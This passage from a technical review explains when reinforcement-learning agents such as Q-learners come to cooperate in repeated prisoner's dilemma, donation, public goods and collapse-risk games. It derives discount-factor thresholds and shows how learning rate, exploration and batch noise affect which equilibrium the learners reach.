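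Longer punishment therefore deters players who are less patient from defecting. A single round of punishment fails at every γ if b is 2c or less, whereas Grim Trigger can work whenever b exceeds c.

Usui and Ueda's payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 give discount-factor thresholds of 0.67 for Win-Stay Lose-Shift and 0.4 for Grim Trigger. These thresholds fit their results against a Win-Stay Lose-Shift opponent at γ = 0.2 and 0.9.

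### From best replies to stable learning

These calculations assume that players know the consequences of their actions. Learners have only estimates, and one player's errors can change what the other learns. Geng and colleagues prove that, for ε-greedy Q-learners with a small α, the best-reply test still gives the right answer. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a strategy for each player.
2. Calculate the Q-values that are correct if everyone follows these strategies apart from random exploration.
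3. Check whether the prescribed action has the highest Q-value, without ties, for every player in every situation.

If the strategies choose the action with the highest value in every situation, the correct Q-values are a stable equilibrium of the learning process, so small errors in the estimates shrink to zero. If another action has a higher value in even one situation, there is no equilibrium in which the players rank these strategies' actions highest.

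The proof relies on the gap between the best action and the next best. Suppose the smallest such gap is 0.4. As long as every estimate is within 0.2 of its correct value, the players still rank the best action highest, so they behave as they would with perfect estimates. Each learner then faces a fixed environment, so its estimates move back to the correct values, as they would if it were learning alone.

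Near such an equilibrium, ε-greedy learners avoid the feedback that made softmax learners cycle in matching pennies. Every small change in a softmax learner's estimates changes its behaviour, and therefore the other player's rewards, whereas an ε-greedy learner changes its behaviour only when its ranking of actions changes. The learning rate therefore does not appear in the thresholds, although it affects how quickly errors shrink. Geng and colleagues show that the same test works for actor-critic learners, again for small learning steps.

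### What accidental moves do to the thresholds

Exploration changes the correct Q-values, so the thresholds depend on ε. The formulas of Geng and colleagues give these values for b = 3 and c = 1:

| Exploration rate ε | Grim Trigger is stable for γ between | Win-Stay Lose-Shift is stable for γ above |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 and 0.995 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 and 0.97 | 0.65 |
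| 0.2 | 0.46 and 0.96 | 0.89 |

Exploration raises both lower limits because it makes cooperation less reliable and punishment less certain. Above ε = 0.23, no γ is high enough for Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

Grim Trigger also has an upper limit on γ, because a very patient player would rather try to restart cooperation than keep defecting. A player that cooperates after mutual defection loses 1, and at ε = 0.01 there is a 1 in 200 chance that the other player cooperates by accident in the same round. Cooperation would then resume and last until the next slip. At γ = 0.9, restored cooperation is worth about 19, so the chance of it is worth less than 0.1, which does not make up for the loss. At γ = 0.999, restored cooperation is worth about 330 and the chance of it about 1.6, which is more than the loss, so Grim Trigger is no longer a best reply to itself.

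At high γ, accidental moves not only interrupt cooperation between Grim Trigger players but also make the strategy itself unstable. In simulations by Geng and colleagues with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, ε fell gradually from 1 to 0.01. At the final ε, Grim Trigger is stable only for γ up to 0.985, while Win-Stay Lose-Shift requires γ of at least 0.26. The learners defected at first, then moved to Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

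### Why Tit-for-Tat fails at every γ

Against a Tit-for-Tat player, cooperating now lowers a player's payoff by c and makes the other player cooperate in the next round, which is worth γb. This comparison is the same whatever happened in the last round, so the best reply is always to cooperate if γ is above c/b and always to defect if it is below. Tit-for-Tat cooperates after some moves and defects after others, so it is never the strict best reply to itself. Unconditional cooperation is not a best reply to itself, because defecting against a player who never responds to defection gains c now and loses nothing later.

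Tit-for-Tat can still help learners reach cooperation. Geng and colleagues also let learners choose among 100 ready-made strategies, each defined by how likely it was to cooperate after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. The learners judged each strategy by its average payoff against the current population, without discounting. Starting from an even mix, they first favoured near-constant defection, then Tit-for-Tat, and then a generous version that cooperates after about a quarter of defections. They then cycled among the generous version, near-constant cooperation and the reverse of Tit-for-Tat, but the cooperation rate stayed close to 100%.

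Players that meet a new partner every round can use reputations instead of memory of past encounters. If everyone can see these reputations, the threshold is again c/b for several well-known reputation rules. It rises for at least the simplest of these rules if players see reputations only part of the time.

### Environments that deteriorate when players defect

A worsening environment can also punish defection. Geng and colleagues analyse a two-state donation game in which cooperating always costs c, but its benefit to the other player is b_A in a productive state and only b_B in a degraded one. The next round takes place in the productive state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state if either defects. The players observe only the current state.

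Suppose both players cooperate in both states. A player that defects once saves c, but the next round is played in the degraded state. Since both players cooperate there, the environment recovers immediately, and the defector loses b_A − b_B for only one round. Cooperation in both states is therefore stable if γ exceeds c/(b_A − b_B).

Alternatively, the players might cooperate only in the productive state. One defection then leaves them in the degraded state permanently, as under Grim Trigger, and the threshold is c/b_A. With b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.2, compared with 0.33 for cooperating in both states.

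The harsher strategy again becomes unstable when very patient players explore. With these payoffs and ε = 0.01, it is stable only up to γ = 0.985. Learners with γ = 0.999 that started by defecting came to cooperate in both states.

Unconditional cooperation fails in the ordinary repeated game, but it can be stable when defection degrades the environment and so lowers later payoffs. The loss from degradation, b_A − b_B, must be greater than c. Otherwise, unconditional cooperation is unstable even when γ is close to 1.

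### Larger groups

In a public goods game, each of k players can contribute c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all k players share it equally. A contributor gets back rc/k from its own contribution, so if r is less than k, contributing lowers its payoff in a single round.

Geng and colleagues let the factor be r_A in a productive state and r_B in a degraded one. The probability of degradation equals the fraction of players that defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. A lone defector in the productive state therefore saves c(1 − r_A/k) and has a 1/k chance of costing itself c(r_A − r_B) in the next round. Comparing the two gives the condition for cooperation in both states:

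k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

This condition is sufficient as long as γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. At lower γ, players in the degraded state may also gain by defecting, which can impose a tighter limit.

With r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, cooperation can hold only if the group size is below about 4.4 at γ = 0.999 and below 3.9 at γ = 0.7. Groups of four therefore need γ above 0.75, and groups of five cannot sustain cooperation at any γ. In simulations with the same r_A and r_B and γ = 0.999, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

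Slower recovery can help larger groups cooperate because it prolongs the punishment. At γ = 0.99, the formula allows groups of up to 17 if full cooperation has a 10% chance per round of restoring the environment, compared with up to 4 if recovery is certain.

Players could also stop cooperating once the environment has degraded. This permanent punishment allows cooperation in groups of up to 18 at γ = 0.9, even with the original recovery rule, and this maximum size grows without bound as γ approaches 1. But under this strategy, one accidental defection can end cooperation, and restoring it requires every player to cooperate by accident in the same round.

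### When the outcome depends on the starting point

Barfuss and colleagues tested the effect of γ in a two-state prisoner's dilemma with their deterministic equations. In both states, a player who defects against a cooperator receives 10 and the cooperator receives 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 in the first state and 4 in the second, and mutual defection gives each player 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The state changes with probability 90% if the players choose different actions and 10% if they choose the same one.

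The best joint outcome here is taking turns. One player cooperates in the first state and the other in the second, so each alternately earns 0 and 10, an average of 5. Barfuss and colleagues therefore describe the game as more a coordination problem than a cooperation problem. A best-reply calculation shows that turn-taking is stable if γ is above about 0.31.

One pair of learners started with slightly different policies: each cooperated with probability 0.51 in one state and 0.49 in the other, with the states reversed between players. At low γ the pair ended up defecting in both states, and above a critical γ it learned to take turns. A second pair, which started with all probabilities at exactly 0.5, had no critical γ and never came close to taking turns, although its cooperation rose gradually as γ approached 1.

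Symmetry explains the difference. The players in the second pair had identical policies and received identical average rewards, so the equations kept them identical forever. They could not take turns, because that requires players to behave differently. Ordinary learners would probably not stay identical, because random events soon make their estimates differ.

Barfuss and colleagues also built a two-state game in which the aim was mutual cooperation. This time, learners that started with all probabilities at 0.5 cooperated once γ was high enough. They did not cooperate when they played either state's game repeatedly on its own, so their cooperation depended on the link between current actions and the next state.

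### Collective action under the risk of collapse

Climate change and overfishing motivate a related model, in which defection raises the risk of a lasting collapse. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) describes a two-player version. In the prosperous state, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets −2. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the probability of collapse in that round. After a collapse, both players get −5 per round whatever they do, and the chance of recovery is 1% per round.

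Suppose both players normally cooperate. Defecting once raises a player's expected reward in the current round from 1 to 2.2, after allowing for the risk of immediate collapse. A collapse would lower the player's reward by 6 in each later round until the environment recovers. At γ = 0.6, the expected discounted loss from these later rounds is about 0.9, less than the immediate gain of 1.2. At γ = 0.8, the loss is about 2.3. The gain and the loss are equal at γ = 0.67.

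Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, simulated this game from 250 random starting points at each γ. Below about 0.7, which is close to the calculated threshold, the learners always ended up defecting, and above about 0.85 they cooperated. In between, the share of starting points that led to cooperation grew with γ. Learning was slowest in this range, and at a γ of about 0.75 it took roughly twice as long as at low γ and ten times as long as at high γ.

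The transition also depended on history, with cooperation needing a higher γ to start than to continue. When the researchers slowly raised γ during learning, the players switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When the researchers then lowered γ, cooperation lasted until about 0.7.

The more severe the collapse, the less patient players must be to sustain cooperation. If the degraded state pays −1 per round instead of −5, the threshold for stable cooperation rises from 0.67 to 0.90, and if it pays −10, the threshold falls to 0.39. *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023), in a section by Barfuss, states more generally that concern for the future can produce cooperation on its own, but only if the collapse is severe enough. The players need not remember each other's actions or retaliate.

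How much players must value the future also depends on when a collapse would come. Barfuss's *On Caring for the Future under Risk of Collapse* refers to collapses that are distant in time as well as severe. If the damage came quickly enough, even players that ignore the future would avoid it. In the two-player example, a collapse with a payoff below −17 would deter a fully myopic player from defecting, because the risk within the current round would outweigh the gain.

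Large groups need the threat of a far more severe collapse to sustain cooperation, since each member has less influence on the risk. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, found that the critical impact per actor approaches a fixed value as the group grows, and that this value does not depend on how much the public good multiplies contributions. The multiplier stops mattering because the share of its own contribution that a contributor gets back shrinks towards zero. The incentive to contribute then depends on the cost of contributing and the small change it makes to the risk of collapse.

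With the parameters of the two-player example, the limiting value is about 2.7 per actor at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ = 0.99. In a group of 100, the collapse would have to make every member lose roughly 270 per round at γ = 0.9, but about 50 at γ = 0.99. The paper suggests that the results help explain why polarised beliefs about human-caused climate change can threaten global agreements. An actor that expects only mild damage needs a higher γ to cooperate than one that expects severe damage.

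### Why passing the threshold is not enough

In the repeated donation game, All-Defect is stable at every γ, because a learner that cooperates with a constant defector loses c and gains nothing in that round or later. With b = 3 and c = 1, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.9 makes Grim Trigger and Win-Stay Lose-Shift stable, but All-Defect remains stable too. Under rare exploration, constant defection also stays stable in the two-state donation and public goods games of Geng and colleagues.

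The simulated learners nevertheless moved from defection to cooperation because each update used a limited sample of rounds, and chance variation in these samples sometimes changed how the learners ranked their actions.

Without such chance events, the starting point determines the outcome. In the collapse model, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues followed two pairs of learners with the same γ and almost the same initial policies. After about 180 updates, both pairs appeared to have settled on the same behaviour, and they kept to it for more than 200 further updates. Then one pair moved to full cooperation and the other to full defection.

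## How learning speed and sampling noise decide which outcome is reached

Although All-Defect is an equilibrium at every γ, simulated learners often leave it. Some start with reward estimates that are too high and try cooperation when defection yields less than they expected. For others, a run of chance events reverses their ranking of the actions. The learning rate α and the number of rounds behind each update determine how easily chance can reverse that ranking, and chance can end cooperation as well as start it.

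### What a single accident does

In this example, Iris and Jerry play with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2 and γ = 0.9, and each makes an accidental move once in 200 rounds. If both play Win-Stay Lose-Shift and have just cooperated, each values cooperating again at 10 and defecting at 9.3. These values are on the unnormalised scale that Ding and colleagues use, and they ignore the small effect of exploration.

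Suppose Jerry now defects by accident. Iris gets −0.2, both players defect once, and then cooperation resumes, so cooperating is worth only 7.9 in this instance. At α = 0.5, her estimate drops from 10 to 8.95, which is below 9.3, so she starts to defect, at least for a while. At α = 0.1, the estimate drops only to 9.79, and it would take about four such accidents in quick succession to reverse her ranking. The estimate recovers during uneventful cooperation between accidents, but only by α(1 − γ), or 1%, of the remaining gap per round.

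A small α also keeps defectors defecting. If both players always defect, defecting is worth 0 and cooperating after mutual defection is worth −0.2. Iris's estimate of cooperation improves only when both players happen to cooperate in the same round, which pays her 1. At α = 0.5, one such round raises the estimate to 0.4, and both players begin to cooperate after mutual defection. At α = 0.1, it raises the estimate only to −0.08, which is still below the value of defecting. The players then need a second such round before failed attempts push the estimate down again, but Jerry cooperates in only one of every 200 rounds in which Iris cooperates by accident.

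With fast learning, an event that happens about every 100 rounds can interrupt cooperation, while the event that starts cooperation happens once in 40,000 rounds. With slow learning, neither event is enough on its own. Simulations are needed to determine which effect of a small α matters more.

### Slow learning combined with patience

Ding and colleagues ran 50 pairs of learners at each combination of α and γ and discarded the first 4 million rounds. When α was low and γ was high, cooperation was high because both players followed Win-Stay Lose-Shift. When α was high and γ was low, both settled on All-Defect. When both α and γ were low, cooperation kept returning but did not last, and the players often switched between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

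For these payoffs, the highly cooperative region lies where γ is above about 0.48 and α is below 0.2/(1.2 − γ²). The largest workable α is therefore 0.28 at γ = 0.7 and 0.51 at γ = 0.9, so more patient learners can learn faster and still cooperate. Both boundaries fit the simulated map well.

The derivation of the second formula is less convincing than its fit. Near the edge, one player sometimes always cooperates while the other, the exploiter, alternates between cooperating and defecting. The formula gives the α at which one unexpected retaliation lowers the value the exploiter assigns to defection to that of steady cooperation. But a larger α would make the exploiter give up sooner, which on its own should help cooperation, so the formula is better read as a summary of the map than as an explanation of why cooperation is on the low-α side.

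Players near the edge also often kept cooperating after the other player had defected. This tolerance makes defection more profitable, and Ding and colleagues suggest that it could be a warning sign of collapse. However, they compared learners with different parameters and did not follow one pair of learners towards a collapse.

They also tested the effect of exploration by switching it off after 200 million rounds. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, continued exploration raised cooperation when the temptation to defect was small and lowered it when the temptation was larger. Continued exploration made little difference in the two settings with faster learning.

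### Cooperation with and without noise

When a simulation ends in cooperation, the outcome alone is not enough to tell whether the starting point or chance was responsible. Barfuss and Meylahn separated the two by running the same kind of learner with and without sampling noise. Their memory-one learners explored at a fixed rate ε and used Expected SARSA, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the average value of the learner's own next action. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In one game T was 1.5 and S was −0.2, and in another they were 1.25 and −0.25.

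In the first game, 1,000 pairs of learners with random starting values used the ordinary version of the algorithm, which updates after every round. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.01, almost all of the pairs ended up cooperating, which took on the order of a million rounds.

In the first game, the minimum discount factor γ at which Win-Stay Lose-Shift is an equilibrium rises with the exploration rate ε, from 0.5 when exploration is very rare to 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3.

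Barfuss and Meylahn then removed the noise by using the deterministic limit, and found that slow learning helps cooperation even when there is no noise to average out. At α = 1, both learners switch immediately to the best reply to the other's last strategy. Whatever the payoffs, γ and ε, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies then lead to Win-Stay Lose-Shift. A smaller α lets the learned values change gradually, so a learner can revise its behaviour in one situation while keeping it in the others. At γ = 0.99, with α and ε both below 0.1, between 40% and 50% of random starting points led to Win-Stay Lose-Shift. With a larger α or ε, more than half led to All-Defect.

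The final experiments restored sampling noise by giving the learners finite batches. With 4,096 or 2,048 rounds per batch, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the share of pairs playing Win-Stay Lose-Shift rose above 80%, about twice the best result without noise. The shares playing All-Defect and Grim Trigger rose at first and then fell. Pairs could now leave any of the three equilibria, but they left Win-Stay Lose-Shift least often.

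### The cost in time

The batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds, a tenth as many as the ordinary algorithm. At these batch sizes, that allows only 24 to 49 updates. The comparison overstates the effect of batching because the batch learners also had three times the learning rate and ten times the exploration rate.

Barfuss and Meylahn went on to vary all three settings, using batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, and measured the results after 2 million rounds. In many combinations, nearly all pairs played Win-Stay Lose-Shift. The settings affected speed and cooperation differently:

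- Exploration at ε = 0.3 led to little cooperation, while ε = 0.03 made learning consistently slower than intermediate rates.
- A larger α made learning faster but in some cases reduced cooperation.
- Batch size had no consistent effect overall. With α and ε at 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds gave high cooperation quickly.

Learning speed matters in practice because rounds can be slow. If two sellers change their prices once a minute, 100,000 rounds take about ten weeks and a million take almost two years. Barfuss and Meylahn therefore advise designers and regulators to examine both whether algorithms learn to cooperate and how fast. They also suspect that an early experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between two learners because the runs were too short and the learners explored too little.

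### Why the wait can grow exponentially

The noise in an update depends on how many samples it averages. If a learner meets a situation and takes a given action there in a fraction π of rounds, a batch of B rounds contains about πB samples of that action. Geng and colleagues show that the variance of the update is then approximately α²v/(πB), where v is the variance of the temporal-difference error in a single round. The typical size of the noise is therefore proportional to α/√B, so halving α or quadrupling B halves it. Estimates of rarely chosen actions are the noisiest because π is small.

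While noise moves the estimates about, the average update keeps pulling them back towards their equilibrium values. Learners leave an equilibrium only if the noise overcomes this pull for long enough to reverse the ranking of two actions. Geng and colleagues calculate how often this happens in a stag hunt between a learner without memory and a copy of itself. For large batches, the main factor in the switching rate is

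exp(−BG² / (ασ²)),

where G is the difference between the two actions' values at the equilibrium and σ² measures how noisy the estimate of this difference is. Only the ratio B/α appears, so doubling the batch changes the exponent exactly as much as halving α.

In one example, mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection 1, defecting on a cooperator 2 and cooperating with a defector 0. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and B rounds in each batch, the exponent is −0.47B for leaving defection and −19.6B for leaving cooperation. Adding ten rounds to each batch makes leaving defection roughly 100 times rarer, but leaving cooperation remains far rarer.

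One reason for the asymmetry is that cooperation leads by 1.85 when both cooperate, while defection leads by only 0.85 when both defect. Noise adds to the asymmetry because a defector's occasional attempts at cooperation earn either 0 or 4, so a few lucky samples can make it greatly overestimate cooperation. A cooperator's estimate of defection is less prone to error because its occasional defections earn 2 or 1. In simulations of this game that started with defection, learners with small batches soon switched to cooperation, while those with large batches kept defecting.

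The share of time that learners spend in each equilibrium also depends on B/α. As this ratio grows and noise falls, learners spend a larger share of the long run in the more robust equilibrium, but the time they need to reach it grows exponentially. In a stag hunt with rare exploration, cooperation is more robust whenever R + S exceeds T + P, meaning that cooperating is the better choice against a player that picks at random. If defection is more robust, a higher B/α favours defection.

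The exponential formula applies to a game in which cooperation is an equilibrium even for learners without memory, and nobody has proved a matching result for memory-one learners in the prisoner's dilemma. The formula still suggests why Barfuss and Meylahn saw no simple effect of batch size. Larger batches make both cooperation and defection harder to leave, and they allow fewer updates in 2 million rounds.

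### Measuring the share of time spent cooperating

Many studies of pricing algorithms reduce exploration to zero over time, so behaviour eventually stops changing. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that real programs would have to keep exploring because demand and competitors change, so they measure the share of time learners spend cooperating.

Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if α is small enough, the learners keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is the best reply to some strategy. Exploration can by chance make both players act as if they were following any pair of strategies for any finite number of rounds. If this lasts long enough, each may learn the best reply to what it sees. Meylahn and Schäfer also conjecture that the share of time spent at each pair settles at a value that does not depend on the starting point.

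The theorem applies only to extremely slow learning. Even under the most favourable assumption about the gaps between Q-values, its formula requires a learning rate α below about 0.0003 at γ = 0.55 and 0.000015 at γ = 0.85. The paper's simulations use learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2, so they test the idea well outside the range the proof covers.

### When cooperation outlasts defection

To leave an equilibrium, a learner must reverse its ranking of the two actions in at least one situation. This is most likely where the two actions' Q-values are closest, so Meylahn and Schäfer use the smallest Q-value gap as a measure of an equilibrium's stability. They predict that cooperation dominates when this gap is larger under Win-Stay Lose-Shift than under All-Defect.

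With very rare exploration, the gap under All-Defect is P − S in every situation. Under Win-Stay Lose-Shift, the smallest gap occurs after both players have made the same choice. It equals γ(R − P) − (T − R), the discounted loss from retaliation minus the immediate gain from defecting. The two gaps are equal when

γ = (T + P − R − S) / (R − P).

With exploration at rate ε, the boundary becomes

γ_c = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

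For T = 1, S = 0, P = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas of Meylahn and Schäfer give the following values.

| Reward for mutual cooperation (R) | Win-Stay Lose-Shift is an equilibrium for γ above | Cooperation should dominate for γ above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.01 (impossible) | 1.31 (impossible) |

For example, at R = 0.7 and γ = 0.75, Win-Stay Lose-Shift is an equilibrium, but learners are expected to defect most of the time. At R = 0.6, no γ is high enough to make Win-Stay Lose-Shift an equilibrium or to keep learners from defecting most of the time.

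In the donation game with vanishing exploration, the boundary is γ = 2c/(b − c), twice the value at which Win-Stay Lose-Shift becomes an equilibrium. A player that cooperates with a defector loses c, so Win-Stay Lose-Shift must beat defection by at least c to match the stability of All-Defect. With b = 5 and c = 1, Win-Stay Lose-Shift becomes an equilibrium at 0.25 and the boundary is 0.5. With b = 3 and c = 1, it becomes an equilibrium at 0.5, but the boundary is 1, which γ cannot exceed.

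Iris and Jerry's game is a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. At ε = 0.01, its boundary is 0.41. This is fairly close to the minimum γ of 0.48 that Ding and colleagues derived by a different method, and well above the equilibrium threshold of about 0.2.

The boundary may also explain the low cooperation that Barfuss and Meylahn found at ε = 0.3, where it is above 1 for both of their games. But at ε = 0.2, which they include among the settings that worked well, the boundary is still 1.20 for the game with the greater temptation. Their learners used batches and a slightly different update rule, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

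The method ignores differences in noise between equilibria. Meylahn and Schäfer justify this because the exploration rate is the same in all of them, although they acknowledge that the fluctuations in the Q-values also depend on the rewards. The differences in noise were large in the stag hunt above, and simulations are needed to determine how much they matter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

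### How well the boundary predicts behaviour

Meylahn and Schäfer fixed T at 1 and S at 0 and tried 13,680 combinations of R, P, α, ε and γ. For each one, they ran ten pairs of learners with different starting values for 200 million rounds. They then checked whether cooperation dominated where the boundary predicted it.

They evaluated the boundary's predictions with the macro F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and gives the two outcomes equal weight. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the same outcome every time scores at most 0.5. They report overall scores of 0.85 to 0.95 for the boundary, but the result depends on what counts as cooperation.

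| Cooperation dominates if | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies take up more than half the time | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Mutual defection occurs in less than half of rounds | About 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs in at least half of rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs more than half as often as between two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The first measure covers five strategies that accounted for 77% to 90% of the time on average. It counts three as cooperative: Win-Stay Lose-Shift, unconditional cooperation, and a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Two players using this last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so counting it as cooperative is fairly generous. Grim Trigger hardly ever appeared.

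Requiring mutual cooperation in half of all rounds is a much stricter test. Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players both cooperate in 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1 but only 67% at ε = 0.2, because each accidental defection also causes a round of mutual defection. Near the boundary, the learners also spent considerable time with one player cooperating and the other defecting, and each player took each role equally often. The boundary therefore predicts well when defection stops dominating, but is much less reliable for predicting when mutual cooperation takes over.

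Within these limits, the prediction is hard to improve. When Meylahn and Schäfer raised or lowered the predicted threshold for R, P or γ, the score fell steadily.

### How long the long-run pattern takes to appear

The learning rate affects how quickly learners move between equilibria, and so how long it takes before the share of time they spend in each one stops depending on where they started. It does not appear in the boundary or in the equilibrium thresholds.

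Meylahn and Schäfer measured this with ten sets of starting values, including very high ones, very low ones and the correct values for each of the three equilibria. They counted the long-run pattern as reached if, after 200 million rounds, the share of time spent in each main strategy differed by less than 5 percentage points across all ten runs. With low α and low ε, many runs failed this test. The exploration rate needed to pass it was roughly proportional to γ/α, so slow learners had to explore more.

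For this reason, the main simulations used only values of α and ε from 0.1 to 0.2. In that range, changing α had little effect on the accuracy of the boundary. The F1 score fell to 0.85 when both rates were 0.05, and to 0.82 when both were 0.025. Many of these slower runs had not yet reached the long-run pattern that the boundary describes, so the lower scores do not show that the boundary is wrong for slow learners.

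High discount factors caused a similar problem. At γ = 0.85, many pairs kept one pattern for a long time before switching to another, so even 200 million rounds did not reliably show their long-run behavior. The variance of Q-value estimates also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Meylahn and Schäfer therefore excluded values of γ above 0.85. This leaves the boundary untested at 0.98 to 0.999, the values that Barfuss and Meylahn and Geng and colleagues used in their simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

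### Leaving defection without luck

Learners with suitable starting values can leave defection even if they never explore. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves this for two players that share one Q-table. Take the payoffs 6, 4, 1 and 0 with γ = 0.9, on the normalised scale where endless mutual cooperation is worth 4 and endless mutual defection is worth 1. Suppose the players have just defected, and their table starts with these values:

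| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3.5 |

Defecting also has the higher value after the players have made different choices, so they begin with All-Defect. Learning then goes through three stages:

1. Both players defect, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 2.5 towards 1. Once it drops below 2, they cooperate after mutual defection.
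2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting together. This lowers the value of defecting after mutual cooperation. Once it drops below 3, they keep cooperating.
3. They now follow Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and the value of continued cooperation rises from 3 towards 4.

For these payoffs, the proof requires the starting value of cooperating after mutual defection to lie between 1 and 2.42, and the starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation to lie between 2.42 and 4. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection started below 1, defection would never look worse and the players would stay with All-Defect. The number 2.42 is the value of defecting after mutual cooperation if the players alternate forever. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 2.42, the players would have no reason to stop alternating.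 In the paper's example runs, breaking any one of the conditions kept the players from reaching Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

Each stage takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. In the example, the first stage takes about 40 rounds at α = 0.1 and 400 at α = 0.01. If the players explore rarely and α is small enough, they reach either Win-Stay Lose-Shift or the alternating pattern with high probability, also in a time proportional to 1/α. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* also reports simulations of 2,000 rounds at γ = 0.6, with 100 runs for each setting. Cooperation was more likely with a smaller α and rarer exploration, and never emerged when players took the lower-ranked action 20% of the time.

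A small α therefore delays cooperation much less when cooperation comes from optimistic starting values than when it depends on noise. Halving α doubles the time needed in the first case. In the stag hunt formula, it doubles the exponent, so a factor that made the wait 1,000 times longer now makes it a million times longer.

The faster route depends heavily on the shared table, which makes both players try cooperation in the same round. If Iris and Jerry had separate tables and Iris switched to cooperation first, she would earn 0 while Jerry earned 6. Her estimate of cooperation would fall, and she might return to defection before Jerry switched.

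## Cooperation among learners that ignore the future

In some simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learners that were both stateless and fully myopic (γ = 0) cooperated in most rounds. This is unexpected because the game's cooperative equilibria require learners to remember the last round and care about the next one, so learners that lack either ability should end up defecting.

In *Cooperation-Eliciting Prisoner's Dilemma Payoffs for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2014) had pairs of such learners play 1,000 rounds with α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1. They fixed T at 100, P at 1 and S at 0, and varied the reward R for mutual cooperation. The last column shows how often both players cooperated after the first 100 rounds, across 1,000 runs.

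| R | Rounds of mutual defection needed first | Rounds with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1% |
| 50 | 8 | 11% |
| 90 | 6 | 68% |
| 99 | 5 | 73% |

At this exploration rate, even two players that rank cooperation first both cooperate in only 90% of rounds, so 73% is close to the maximum.

### One lucky round

The middle column comes from a condition for leaving mutual defection. Moriyama had published a first version in 2009, which assumed that the value of defection had already fallen as far as it could. The 2014 paper drops this assumption. In its worst case, a learner has exploited a cooperator for so long that it values defection at T and cooperation at S. Both players then defect for l rounds, after which both happen to cooperate. For γ = 0, this single round of mutual cooperation is enough to make the learner rank cooperation first if

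(1 − α)S + αR ≥ P + (1 − α)^l (T − P).

The left side is the value of cooperation after one update towards R. The right side is the value of defection after l updates towards P. With R = 99, the left side is 24.75, and defection falls below that after 5 rounds. With R = 10, the left side is 2.5, and defection takes 15 rounds to fall below it. Accidental moves often cut such runs of mutual defection short. At ε = 0.1, two defectors get through 5 rounds without an accident 60% of the time, but through 15 rounds only 21% of the time.

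Cooperation therefore starts most easily when R is close to T, P is close to S, and both R and T are far above P and S. This condition doesn't cover how long cooperation lasts, which probably matters more in this experiment. Raising R from 50 to 90 shortens the required run only from 8 rounds to 6, but it multiplies cooperation by six. At R = 50, a player that accidentally defects on a cooperator doubles its reward and soon learns to defect again.

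### How outdated estimates restore cooperation

Suppose Iris and Jerry are stateless learners with γ = 0, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and they play the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −1.

While Iris and Jerry both rank cooperation first, each cooperates in 19 of every 20 rounds, so their estimates of cooperation's value stay current, at about 2.8. Each defects by accident once in 20 rounds and usually earns 4, which slightly raises the estimated value of defection. If Iris starts with an estimate of 2 for defection, five accidental defections, or about 100 rounds, raise it to 2.82, and she then ranks defection first. Suppose Jerry's estimate for defection is still 2.6.

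| | Iris: cooperate / defect | Jerry: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| Before Iris switches | 2.80 / 2.82 | 2.80 / 2.60 |
| After Iris defects on Jerry | 2.80 / 2.94 | 2.42 / 2.60 |
| After both defect | 2.80 / 2.64 | 2.42 / 2.34 |

After Iris exploits him once, Jerry switches to defection. Both players then defect for one round, which lowers their values for defection. Their values for cooperation don't change because neither cooperated in that round, so both players rank cooperation first again. If Jerry's value for defection had started at 2.75, he would have exploited Iris for a round, and they would have returned to cooperation two rounds later.

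The learners err by comparing values from different periods. Each last updated its value for cooperation mostly while the other was cooperating, then updated its value for defection while the other was defecting. It therefore compares 3 with 0, although in any round it is choosing between 3 and 4 (if the other cooperates) or between −1 and 0 (if the other defects).

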